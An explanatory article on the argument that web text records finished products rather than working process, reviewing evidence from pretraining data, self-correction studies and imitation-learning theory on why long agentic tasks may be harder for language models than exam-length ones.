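# Web Text as a Record of Finished Products, and Why Long Tasks May Be Harder for Language Models than Exams

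## What the argument says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text that people have put on the internet. Most of that text is finished work, such as an essay after its last revision, a proof without the failed attempts, or a program that runs. Since 2023, several writers have argued that models should therefore do well at tasks that resemble finished texts, especially exam questions, and badly at projects that take several days, because hardly anyone publishes an hour-by-hour record of such a project. Much valuable work, from building software to running a scientific study, takes days or months, so this prediction bears on how soon AI systems could do it.

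### Pretraining and finished products

The first stage of a model's training is pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, describe the procedure. The model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output, start at random values. At each position in a passage the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then looks up the word that really came next and adjusts the parameters so that this word would get a higher probability another time. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

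L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. To produce text, the software picks a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

Karpathy (2023), in the talk "State of GPT" at a Microsoft conference that May, said pretraining accounted for 99% of the computation that went into a model of the time. He gave the example of a Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

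The loss above is a sum with one term for each token in the file, so it has no term for a chapter the author cut or a day the author spent on a wrong idea. A model may still learn something about this unseen work, because predicting a finished text well can require some grasp of how the author produced it, but the model gets no direct practice at the work itself.

For example, a programmer might spend a week writing a small program that sends appointment reminders, then publish the 300 lines of working code on a code-sharing site. Most of the week goes on one fault, which makes some reminders arrive an hour late. The programmer blames the mail server, then the database, then adds lines that print the time at every stage, learns nothing from them and removes them. On Thursday, the programmer notices that all the late reminders fell after the clocks had changed, and fixes the fault with one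 line. The published code is the finished product, while a process record would also include the work that led to it, such as the mail server theory and the reason for dropping it.

A task is in distribution for a model when it is similar enough to the training data that the model can succeed by continuing familiar patterns. Tasks can be more or less in distribution. Writing a function that converts a time from one zone to another is well in distribution, because the web contains many such functions. Taking over the reminder program on the Tuesday, with a wrong theory in the notes and a choice to make about what to test next, is less so. The time zone function is an exam-length task, which is self-contained, takes a person minutes to a few hours, and ends in one short text. A long task is a connected piece of work that takes a day or more, in which later steps depend on what the worker tried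 earlier.

### Newman's essay

Steve Newman (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *Process vs. Product*, published in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. He argued that such models were poorly suited to exploratory, iterative work because they were trained on the results of that work. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Conan Doyle worked out the plots. Similarly, it probably included working code but not the debugging behind it.

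Newman illustrated the argument with long multiplication. Teachers show children a method for multiplying large numbers and have them practise it, rather than handing out a list of correct products and hoping they spot the pattern. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts to multiply 3523 by 5573. Newman conceded in a footnote that the example was a little unfair, because the way these models split text into tokens makes it hard for them to separate a number into digits. The ten failures are therefore weak evidence that the models struggle because their training text leaves out the process.

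The essay's better example is writing a textbook. An author drafting a chapter word by word from an outline notices that the next concept depends on an idea planned for later in the book. The right next step is to leave the draft and change the outline. At other moments it is to look something up, or to go back and change an earlier example. A model that has learned to add the next word has learned only one of these steps. One alternative is for the model to split the job into parts at the start and then do each part separately, which is roughly how Auto-GPT, a popular program of that year, worked. Newman doubted that this would get far, because the steps of a deep task become clear only during the work, and because the instructions for each part would have to include a lot of context in a form that ordinary writing seldom takes.

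The remaining problem was where to find examples of process, since nobody has a database of a trillion steps in the writing of novels. One source is people at work, and Newman cited a Google model that had learned from programmers' successive edits. The other is trial and error through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against itself. But novels can't be scored by who wins, so it was unclear to Newman how a developer would score a million machine-written ones. Feedback would also be scarce, because a long attempt may yield only a single score at the end, whereas pretraining gives a correction at every word.

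Newman therefore forecast that developers would have to train models on the iterative process of building and refining solutions. This would take new techniques for producing the data and judging the results, and developers might need separate techniques for each significant task. Newman did not expect the next few generations of GPT models to amount to human-level general intelligence. The essay also lists things that could make this training easier. A model might need fewer examples to learn a process if the examples show the process rather than only its results. Training on one task often gives a head start on another. People also learn from far less data than models do. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for twenty years would have played 73,000, compared with the tens of millions that Newman attributed to AlphaGo.

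The essay is unusually clear about how it could turn out wrong, and names three ways:

- A breakthrough lets models learn from small amounts of data, as people do, so that an AI could become a software engineer by taking a university course. Newman called this the wild card, but thought that human-level AI would take more than one such breakthrough.
- After a few more generations, models become able to talk themselves through a complex piece of work step by step, perhaps helped by suitable examples in training. Newman was fairly sceptical, and expected that some task-specific training would still be necessary.
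- A later model has absorbed so many finished products that it can write a textbook or devise a better algorithm in one pass, by a very deep kind of pattern matching. Newman thought this unlikely, on an intuition about computational complexity.

*Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, a follow-up essay from the same summer, explains part of that intuition. Newman wrote that plotting a novel or writing a tricky piece of code is a complex optimisation problem, and that no person or machine solves such problems in a single step. The essay is mainly about a different obstacle, memory. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the running text it works from only grows, with no way to correct or delete an entry, so the model has no good place to keep a project's changing plans. This complicates the argument from missing process. A model could have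 learned from perfect records of how people debug and still lose track of a project on its third day, and from the outside that failure would look much like one caused by missing records.

The second item on the list soon became relevant. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In a summary of a post on o1 and AlphaProof, Google's system for proving theorems, Newman observed that both relied on training data that showed the path to a solution as well as the solution, rather than on greater scale. This supports the 2023 diagnosis fairly well, because adding process to the training did help. The pessimism about timing held up less well, since the new technique arrived in little more than a year. o1 did not settle the part of the forecast about whether developers must repeat the effort for each kind of work.

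### Other statements of the idea

Karpathy, who was then at OpenAI, had made a similar observation about writing a single sentence a few weeks before Newman. Suppose a writer wants to say that California's population is 53 times that of Alaska. The writer realises they don't remember either figure, looks both up, recognises that they can't reliably divide 39.2 by 0.74 in their head, uses a calculator, checks whether 53 is plausible, writes a clumsy version, deletes it and tries again. The training set contains only the final sentence. Karpathy said that a model trained on such text will, by default, imitate the next token without checking its work or correcting its mistakes.

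The talk conflates two difficulties. The inner monologue is missing from the data, and a model uses about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the thought behind it. The second would remain true even with perfect data, but having the model write out its steps eases it directly by spreading the work over more tokens. Karpathy also gave an example that fits poorly with the idea that pretraining leaves models unable to check themselves. When asked for a poem that does not rhyme, GPT-4 might produce one that rhymes, but if then asked whether it had met the assignment, it could tell that it had not and try again. GPT-4 could check its work but did not do so without being asked, which is probably much easier to fix than an inability to check.

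Peter Medawar (1964) complained that published work hides the process behind it long before language models were trained on web text. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist answered yes. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, not that scientists fake facts. The standard format presents the results first, as if the scientist had collected them without any expectations, and discusses what they might mean only afterwards. Medawar argued that real inquiry starts with an expectation, which determines which experiments scientists do and which observations they treat as relevant. He therefore wanted the discussion moved to the front of the paper.

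If Medawar was right, papers misrepresent the research process as well as omitting parts of it, and a model that learned how research proceeds from the order of a paper's sections would learn it backwards. Medawar also held that hypotheses arise by guesswork and inspiration, a process that belongs to psychology rather than logic, so even a complete laboratory notebook might not record how they arose.

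*Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post from February, makes a recent version of the argument using an example from physics. Physicists found that a quantity many would have expected to be zero was not, and worked out examples that grew messier as they added particles. They then used OpenAI's reasoning models to find a simple general formula and prove it. People had supplied the opening, and *Hypothesis* asks why that step might be hard for AI. It suggests that creativity consists of recombining ideas and filtering them through experience, which a machine could in principle do, but that scientists do not write this part down. Mathematics papers often leave out even the motivation, and students depend on mentors to fill the same gap. The post offers this as a suspicion and does not test it. It also concerns originality rather than task length, which is a separate matter because a good idea may take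 only a minute and a week of debugging may need no new ideas. Like Newman's essay, it claims that a weakness in models can come from what people leave unwritten.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the argument out formally. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The web mostly holds finished products and few process records.
2. Models do well where their training text resembles the task.
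3. Answers to exam-length tasks resemble web text.
4. The course of a long task does not resemble web text.
5. Nothing else in a model's training or equipment supplies what is missing.

Premise 1 is a claim about quantities, and a census of the training text would test it. The census would need to measure the total amount of process records and the range of work they cover, as well as their share of the text, because a small share can still be a large amount. One thousandth of the 1.4 trillion tokens in Karpathy's example would be 1.4 billion tokens.

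Good experimental evidence from short tasks supports premise 2, that resemblance helps. McCoy and colleagues gave eleven tasks to five models of the GPT-4 generation and compared common versions with rare ones of equal difficulty. One task was a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did well on the first and poorly on the second, although the procedure is the same. GPT-4 also decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

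These experiments hold difficulty fixed and vary familiarity. Comparing exams with projects cannot do that, because projects are also longer and leave more room for error. A fair test of the argument would compare long tasks that take a person the same time but differ in how fully people have documented the work. If missing records are the cause, models should do clearly better on the well-documented tasks.

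Premise 3, on exams, has some support in how models behaved before anyone trained them to be assistants. Karpathy described giving such a model a page of questions and answers that ends with an unanswered question. The model answers it by continuing the document, so the format is evidently familiar. But a sample answer to a hard exam question is also a finished product that leaves out the rough work, and so is the sentence about California. The process is missing for tasks of every length. Methods that have helped models with problems that take a person an hour, such as writing out the steps or training on paths to solutions, may therefore help with longer ones too. Someone who believes the argument has to explain why these methods would stop helping once a task takes a day.

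Premise 4 is hard to assess because "the course of a long task" could mean the single steps or their sequence. Many single steps in the reminder project look like ordinary web text, such as reading an error message or writing a line that prints the time. The web seldom shows the whole sequence, including the dead ends and the decisions to abandon them. Records of where agents fail would help test the premise. (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again.) If agents carry out the steps well but choose badly among them, for example by sticking with the mail server theory until Friday, the records would support the premise. If they fail at single steps, something else explains the failures.

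The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the easiest premise to overturn. After pretraining, developers can train models on recordings of people at work, let them learn from their own attempts, and build software that keeps notes and runs tests for them. If any of these is enough, the pessimistic prediction fails even if the first four premises are true.

The argument can be used to support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that models learn long tasks later than exam-length ones and need more resources to do so. The strong conclusion is that long tasks stay out of reach until someone finds a new method. McCoy and colleagues make the same distinction about their own results, claiming that some tasks are harder for language models than others but expressly not claiming that models cannot do them. They found that GPT-4 translated English into the most common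 form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%, so the rare form was harder but not impossible. Premises 1 to 4 support the weak conclusion at most. The strong conclusion also requires premise 5, and it can be tested against growth in the length of tasks that agents complete.

Newman held a version of the strong conclusion, but whether it can be tested depends on what counts as a new method. Reinforcement learning was already an old technique in 2023, and the essay describes it. If applying it to language models counts as a new method, almost no amount of progress could refute the claim that a new method was necessary. The more specific suggestion that developers would need to build new data and evaluations for each significant task could be refuted. If a model trained on long programming projects also got better at a quite different kind of long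 work without training in it, that would be evidence against the suggestion.

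## What web text records and what it leaves out

The argument's first premise, that the web holds finished products and few records of how they were made, is true of most web pages. Recipes, news stories and company home pages seldom come with their drafts. But some people, especially programmers, do their work in public, and their sites hold a large amount of text about work in progress. The software that prepares web data for training favours clean text and removes repetition, so it discards much of this material.

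### Process records on the web

Programmers usually keep a project in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved change, called a commit, with its date and a short message. On GitHub, the best-known site for sharing code, they also report faults in issue threads and propose changes in pull requests, which other programmers review before accepting. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, gathered 12.1 million accepted pull requests to train NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They left out projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's version of a "like", and several kinds of low-quality change. The collection came to 217 billion tokens.

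The 217 billion tokens of pull requests equal about 15% of the entire training text in Karpathy's 2023 example, but that is small compared with what developers use today. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026), a report on an open model for command-line work, puts that model's training text before final tuning at 29 trillion tokens. The pull requests would make up 0.75% of it. Much of the 217 billion is also surrounding code, which Singhal and colleagues included to show what each change applied to. For software, the premise is right that process records are a small share of training text, but the absolute amount is large.

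The individual records often contain little. Singhal and colleagues also rebuilt the histories of some 378,000 files from 6,550 projects, and the median history had three commits. Programmers mostly commit changes they want to keep, so the week of work on the reminder program might leave two commits, with no mention of the mail server in either.

Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow preserve more mistakes, because people who ask for help often describe what they have tried. The programmer might post the mail server theory, and a stranger might reply that the clocks have just changed. Readers can then see the wrong theory and the answer, but not how the stranger got from one to the other.

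The Polymath projects come closest to a full public record of research. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of a blog to work on a problem together in the comments, and encouraged them to post incomplete or possibly wrong ideas. Within weeks they found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics, and the threads still show approaches that failed. But there have been fewer than twenty numbered Polymath projects, so their threads add almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

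| Record | What it captures | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit histories | Saved versions in order, with a message for each | Edits undone before saving, test runs, rejected ideas |
| Issue threads and pull requests | Reports of faults, suspected causes, reviewers' objections | Private debugging and most of the output that programmers saw |
| Build and test logs | Errors exactly as the computer printed them | What the programmer made of them |
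| Mailing lists | Arguments about design, successive versions of a change | Work before the first message |
| Wikipedia histories and talk pages | Every saved version, disputes over wording and sources | Searching, reading and offline drafts |
| Question-and-answer sites | Failed attempts and a fix | How the person answering found the fix |
| Polymath projects | Tentative ideas, errors and corrections | Private calculations |
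| Transcripts of live coding | Spoken reasoning and mistakes as they happen | The code and output on the screen |

Most of the web's records of how work was done concern software, and a few concern mathematics or the writing of encyclopedia articles. Consultants, laboratory scientists and novelists keep most of their process in private files and conversations.

### What training pipelines throw away

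A developer can collect data from a site full of process records and still leave most of that process out of a model's training data. The first loss occurs when the developer copies only the current state of a project. According to Singhal and colleagues, pretraining collections have historically presented code as individual files rather than whole projects, and a snapshot shows the code only in its final state. A snapshot of the reminder program would include the line that fixed the fault, but nothing to show that it was a fix.

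The pipeline in *IQuest-Q1* cleans its text, filters it for quality, and then deletes exact and approximate duplicates. These steps are sensible, since the web is full of spam and copied pages. But an automatic quality filter can also remove threads of half-sentences, pasted error messages and abandoned guesses, because they can resemble low-quality text.

Even a pipeline designed to record how work gets done can discard the messier parts. For pull requests linked to an issue, Singhal and colleagues used a language model to check whether the change matched the reported problem. It flagged seven kinds of mismatch, including reversals of earlier changes, partial fixes and vaguely described problems. The team repaired the examples it could and removed the rest. The resulting data has clearer examples of how a request leads to a change, but fewer examples of people working on a half-solved problem.

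Removing near-duplicates is especially likely to delete drafts. A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. Suppose an author posts a 1,000-word draft, then a final version with 20 scattered words changed. Each version contains 996 runs of five words, and each changed word alters five of them. The versions therefore share 896 of 1,096 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software would delete one of the versions, and with it the evidence of what the author revised.

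Finally, developers usually split long documents into windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens for pretraining to save computation, as Singhal and colleagues note. A model can use only earlier text from the same window to predict the next token. Singhal and colleagues' pull requests average about 18,000 tokens with the surrounding code, so even the larger window would split a typical one into three pieces. If a wrong theory landed in the first piece and the test that refuted it in the third, the model would train on both but get no practice at connecting them.

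### How long a day's work would be

Exam answers fit easily into such a window. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, to two versions of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3-Base was a base model, meaning it had been through pretraining but not the later tuning, and its correct answers averaged 621 characters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the same model after reinforcement learning, and its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters because it wrote out much more of its reasoning. At roughly four characters per token, those lengths are about 155 and 1,240 tokens.

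OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, contains 14.7 billion tokens in 6.3 million documents, or about 2,300 tokens per document. Many ordinary web pages are shorter.

We can estimate the length of a day-long task from NVIDIA's collection of agent trajectories, which are full sequences of an agent's actions and observations during a task. The collection has 39.4 billion tokens and about 30 million tool calls, or about 1,300 tokens per call, including the agent's own text and the output it received. At one call a minute, an eight-hour task would take 480 calls and about 630,000 tokens.

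| Text | Approximate tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short exam answer | 155 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, in Liu and colleagues |
| Exam answer with long reasoning | 1,240 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in Liu and colleagues |
| Mathematical web page | 2,300 | Average in OpenWebMath |
| Existing agent trajectory | up to 39,000 | Average over more than a million, in Singhal and colleagues |
| Eight-hour task | 630,000 | 480 actions at 1,300 tokens each |

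The last figure could easily be several times too high or too low, since it depends on how often the worker acts. At one action every five minutes, it falls to about 126,000 tokens, which is still more than fifteen pretraining windows of 8,000 tokens. Agents already produce trajectories in this range. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks, one Nemotron model filled its 256,000-token window in 4.1% of attempts.

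Models train on novels, so length alone does not make a text unfamiliar. But pretraining on short windows divides any long text, including a novel, into many pieces, so the model gets little practice at using something it read 100,000 tokens earlier. Developers partly make up for this with a later stage of training on longer windows. NVIDIA, for example, pretrains its Nemotron models on windows of 8,000 tokens and then extends the windows to a million.

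### Checking and backtracking in web mathematics

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether the missing records affect what a model can learn by changing how much of the working process a model had seen. They started with a puzzling difference between two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

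Gandhi and colleagues looked for an explanation in four habits:

- verification, or checking a result along the way
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is not working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and also more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can't reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

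The team then had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions to Countdown puzzles that displayed chosen habits, and trained Llama on 1,000 of them before the reinforcement learning began. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the team also trained versions of Llama on empty reasoning and on meaningless filler of the same length. Those versions stayed at about 30–35%.

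In one test, every example solution showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after these examples as after correct ones. It had apparently been missing examples of how to search, whether or not the search succeeded. Authors tend to delete this kind of text, since few people publish a careful attempt that reached the wrong result.

To see how common the habits are on the web, Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model count them in 200,000 documents sampled at random from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections assembled for mathematical reasoning. Verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. The team then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one with many examples of the four habits and one with very few. Llama trained on the first set reached Qwen's level after reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the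 second improved little.

The rich set's 8.3 million tokens are about six millionths of the 1.4 trillion in Karpathy's example. That such a small amount of text made a large difference is good evidence that missing process can hold a model back and that developers can fix this with little data. But the larger Qwen model had rewritten each document in the set as a question, a train of thought and an answer, with instructions to include the habits. The experiment therefore shows that adding process works, but not that the web already has it in usable form. Countdown is also a puzzle that takes minutes, so the result does not tell us whether the same habits would be enough for a week of debugging.

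### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

Other researchers have found more self-correction in base models than a strict reading of the argument would predict. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, and searched the answers for signs that the model had reconsidered its work. Nearly all the models showed such signs at least sometimes. One answer from DeepSeek-V3-Base breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This was notable because DeepSeek had described such moments as emerging in R1-Zero through reinforcement learning.

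The two studies conflict less than they may seem to. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and counted the question if even one answer showed self-correction, so a habit can meet this standard and still be rare. The models in the Countdown experiment differed in how often they used the habits.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from ordinary web pages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 23.8% when given four worked examples first, which is the usual way to get answers from a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers pretrained it on questions joined to their answers. If they are right, Qwen's head start in Countdown may come partly from text that Alibaba added deliberately. Recently gathered pretraining text may also include answers written by earlier models.

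Liu and colleagues give two reasons not to put too much weight on self-correction. When they sampled 100 answers per question from R1-Zero, the answers with self-correction were no more accurate than the others for nearly half of the questions. They also found that finished solutions can help a great deal. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on the five tests from 3.3% to only 6.8%. When the model was first trained further on mathematical web text and then on competition problems with their solutions, reinforcement learning brought it to 20.7%. Competition mathematics requires knowledge that Countdown does not, so a model can fail at it because it has seen too little mathematics, regardless of how much of people's working it has seen.

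*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tracked self-correction during pretraining, using 40 copies of OLMo-2, an open model family, saved at different points in training. The researchers inserted errors into worked solutions, added the word "Wait," and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer. They tested each copy on six sets of tasks, for 240 combinations of copy and task set. Of these, 231 showed at least one case of a model dealing with an error from another source, but only 154 showed at least one of a model reconsidering its own mistake.

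One success per combination is a low bar, so the trend is more informative. Accuracy on these tasks rose steadily with pretraining computation. Its correlation with the logarithm of computation averaged 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This fits Karpathy's example of GPT-4, which could tell that its poem broke the instructions once someone asked. Pretraining text evidently contains enough examples of people catching mistakes for a model to learn how, but not enough to make it a reliable habit.

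### Measuring how unfamiliar agent work is

So far the evidence concerns short puzzles. For agent work, researchers can measure a model's familiarity directly by taking trajectories that the model has not trained on and calculating how well it predicts them. *IQuest-Q1* describes using this measure, called bits per byte, throughout pretraining and mid-training, a later stage of next-token training on selected data. Its formula is

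bits per byte = −(1/B) × [log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂) + … + log₂ p(tₙ)]

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the agent's text and B is its length in bytes. This is the pretraining loss, with the same probabilities p, in different units. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. A lower score means that the model found the text less surprising.

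Suppose the agent's next action is the command "pytest test_clock.py", which is 20 bytes and four tokens long. One model gives the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and almost 1. These correspond to 1, 1, 3 and 0 bits, for a total of 5 bits and a score of 5/20 = 0.25 bits per byte. A second model gives lower probabilities to running a test now and to testing the clock, so its probabilities are 1/16, 1/2, 1/32 and almost 1. Its total is 4 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 10 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte.

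Real scores are often lower. Singhal and colleagues measured 0.171 bits per byte for a Nemotron base model on the most important actions in a set of agent trajectories, and 0.140 after mid-training on software records and agent trajectories. The difference per byte is small, but it adds up over a long action. At these rates, a 1,000-byte action would take 171 bits to encode before mid-training and 140 after, so the mid-trained model would give it about two billion (2³¹) times the probability.

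The same base model scored 0.238 on ordinary code from projects it had not trained on, so it predicted agent work more easily than finished code. This is more likely because an agent's edit often repeats code it has just read than because the model was more familiar with agent work, which would be the reverse of what the argument predicts. Bits per byte therefore works better for comparing models on the same trajectories than for comparing different kinds of text.

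Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, made such a comparison with ten base models. They replayed successful trajectories, ran the tests after every code change, and found the step where they first passed. They then compared each model's bits per byte on that step with its fully trained version's performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for each repair. The two rankings almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 means the same order. The corresponding correlation for HumanEval, an older test of writing single short functions, was −0.394.

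This result supports the view that skill at exam-length tasks is a poor guide to agent work. But the result covers only ten models, and strong models may score too similarly on HumanEval for their order to mean much. RepoBench, which tests whether a model can predict the next line of existing code given other files from the same project, had a correlation of 0.830. It contains no record of how people worked, so some of what matters may be the ability to use a large body of code. Singhal and colleagues also found that bits per byte did not track later results closely enough to help them choose between training recipes.

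Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested base models more directly by having them act as agents. They started each attempt with three steps from another model's trajectory, so that the base model had a pattern to continue, and then let it work alone. One of their own models, which had not yet trained on any trajectories, produced valid tool calls 97% of the time, but only 36% of its attempts ended in a change that could be applied to the code, and 10% solved the problem. After the next stage of training, which added trajectories and lengthened the training window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it solved 27%. Because both changed at once, the trajectories may not account for all of the improvement.

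A model that solves one problem in ten without any trajectory data has learned a fair amount about this kind of work from other pretraining text. Qin and colleagues also examined two other base models, which ran tests in 86% and 77% of attempts but made a valid new edit after a failed test only 32% and 28% of the time. The fully trained versions did so 64% and 57% of the time, although they ran in somewhat different software. The base models could usually run a test, which is a single step that web text often shows. They were much worse at responding when the test failed, and finished code does not include those responses.

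## Why copying finished work could fail over many steps

Some base models can run a test but seldom respond well when it fails. Researchers have studied this problem for years in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions. An expert player of a racing game keeps the car near the middle of the track, so recordings of the expert contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A program that copies the recordings will eventually drift a little and reach a position the expert never reached. It has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and take it further off course.

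Finished products leave a larger gap than recordings of an expert, which at least show every action. The published reminder program, for example, shows none of the week's debugging.

### How mistakes grow with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast the damage can grow. Their result concerns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from the current state, and uses these quantities:

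- T is the number of steps in the task.
- π is the learner's policy and π* is the expert's.
- J(π) is the total cost to expect when the learner does the whole task, with each step costing between 0 and 1.
- ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

The bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The limit grows with the square of the task's length, T, because both the chance of a mistake and the loss that can follow it grow with T. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake it may not recover, which can add a loss of up to 1 at each of as many as T steps. If ε is 0.001, the extra loss is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200, so doubling the length quadruples the limit.

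The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles pretraining. A learner practises predicting each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then must predict from its own previous output. If it errs 1% of the time in practice, it can then make on average about 0.5 mistakes in a sequence of 10 items and 29 in a sequence of 100. If its error rate had stayed at 1%, it would have averaged 0.1 mistakes in the shorter sequence and 1 in the longer.

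Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner to copy the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The learner now gets examples of what to do after its own mistakes. For a policy that errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, the bound becomes

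J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200. This growth is linear only if the expert can recover within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, such as deleting the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee for DAgger itself also adds a constant and assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks do not generally meet.

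The idea still works for language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a small student model and a larger teacher take turns within each attempt at a software repair, and recorded what the teacher would do at every turn. A student with 8 billion parameters then solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative. DAgger also beat training on the teacher's own successful attempts. For such agents, the "state" includes all the text in the model's context. As *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out, both the student's earlier reasoning and the code can therefore drift from the teacher's examples.

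The theoretical case against plain copying is weaker than it was in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which is used in pretraining. They proved that the gap between the copying program's performance and the expert's can be kept to growing only in proportion to the number of steps, and can be kept from growing at all if the total reward for a task does not depend on how many steps it has. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, programs that copied an expert fell no further behind it on longer runs.

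The proofs assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that one policy covers every step. The linear result also requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Most importantly for web text, the learner must see every state and action in the expert's demonstrations. The work of Foster and colleagues therefore weakens the claim that copying must fail over many steps, but it gives little reason to expect success from a model that has only the finished file to copy.

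### What repairing errors is worth

A simpler calculation shows why recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. The probability of success becomes

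[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error. The agent then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

Real agents repair fewer errors than that. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks. The agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its desktop errors, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. The table applies some of these rates to an imaginary agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

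| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 32.8% (web tasks) | 51% | 0.1% | 103 steps |
| 54.8% (desktop tasks) | 64% | 1.1% | 153 steps |
| 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop tasks) | 71% | 3.3% | 203 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the task, then repairing nine errors in ten, rather than none, makes success about 2.5 times as likely over 100 steps and about 8,500 times as likely over 1,000. Finished products don't show the repairs that went into them. If a model has therefore learned little about repair, it will lose some marks on an exam but fail at almost every long project.

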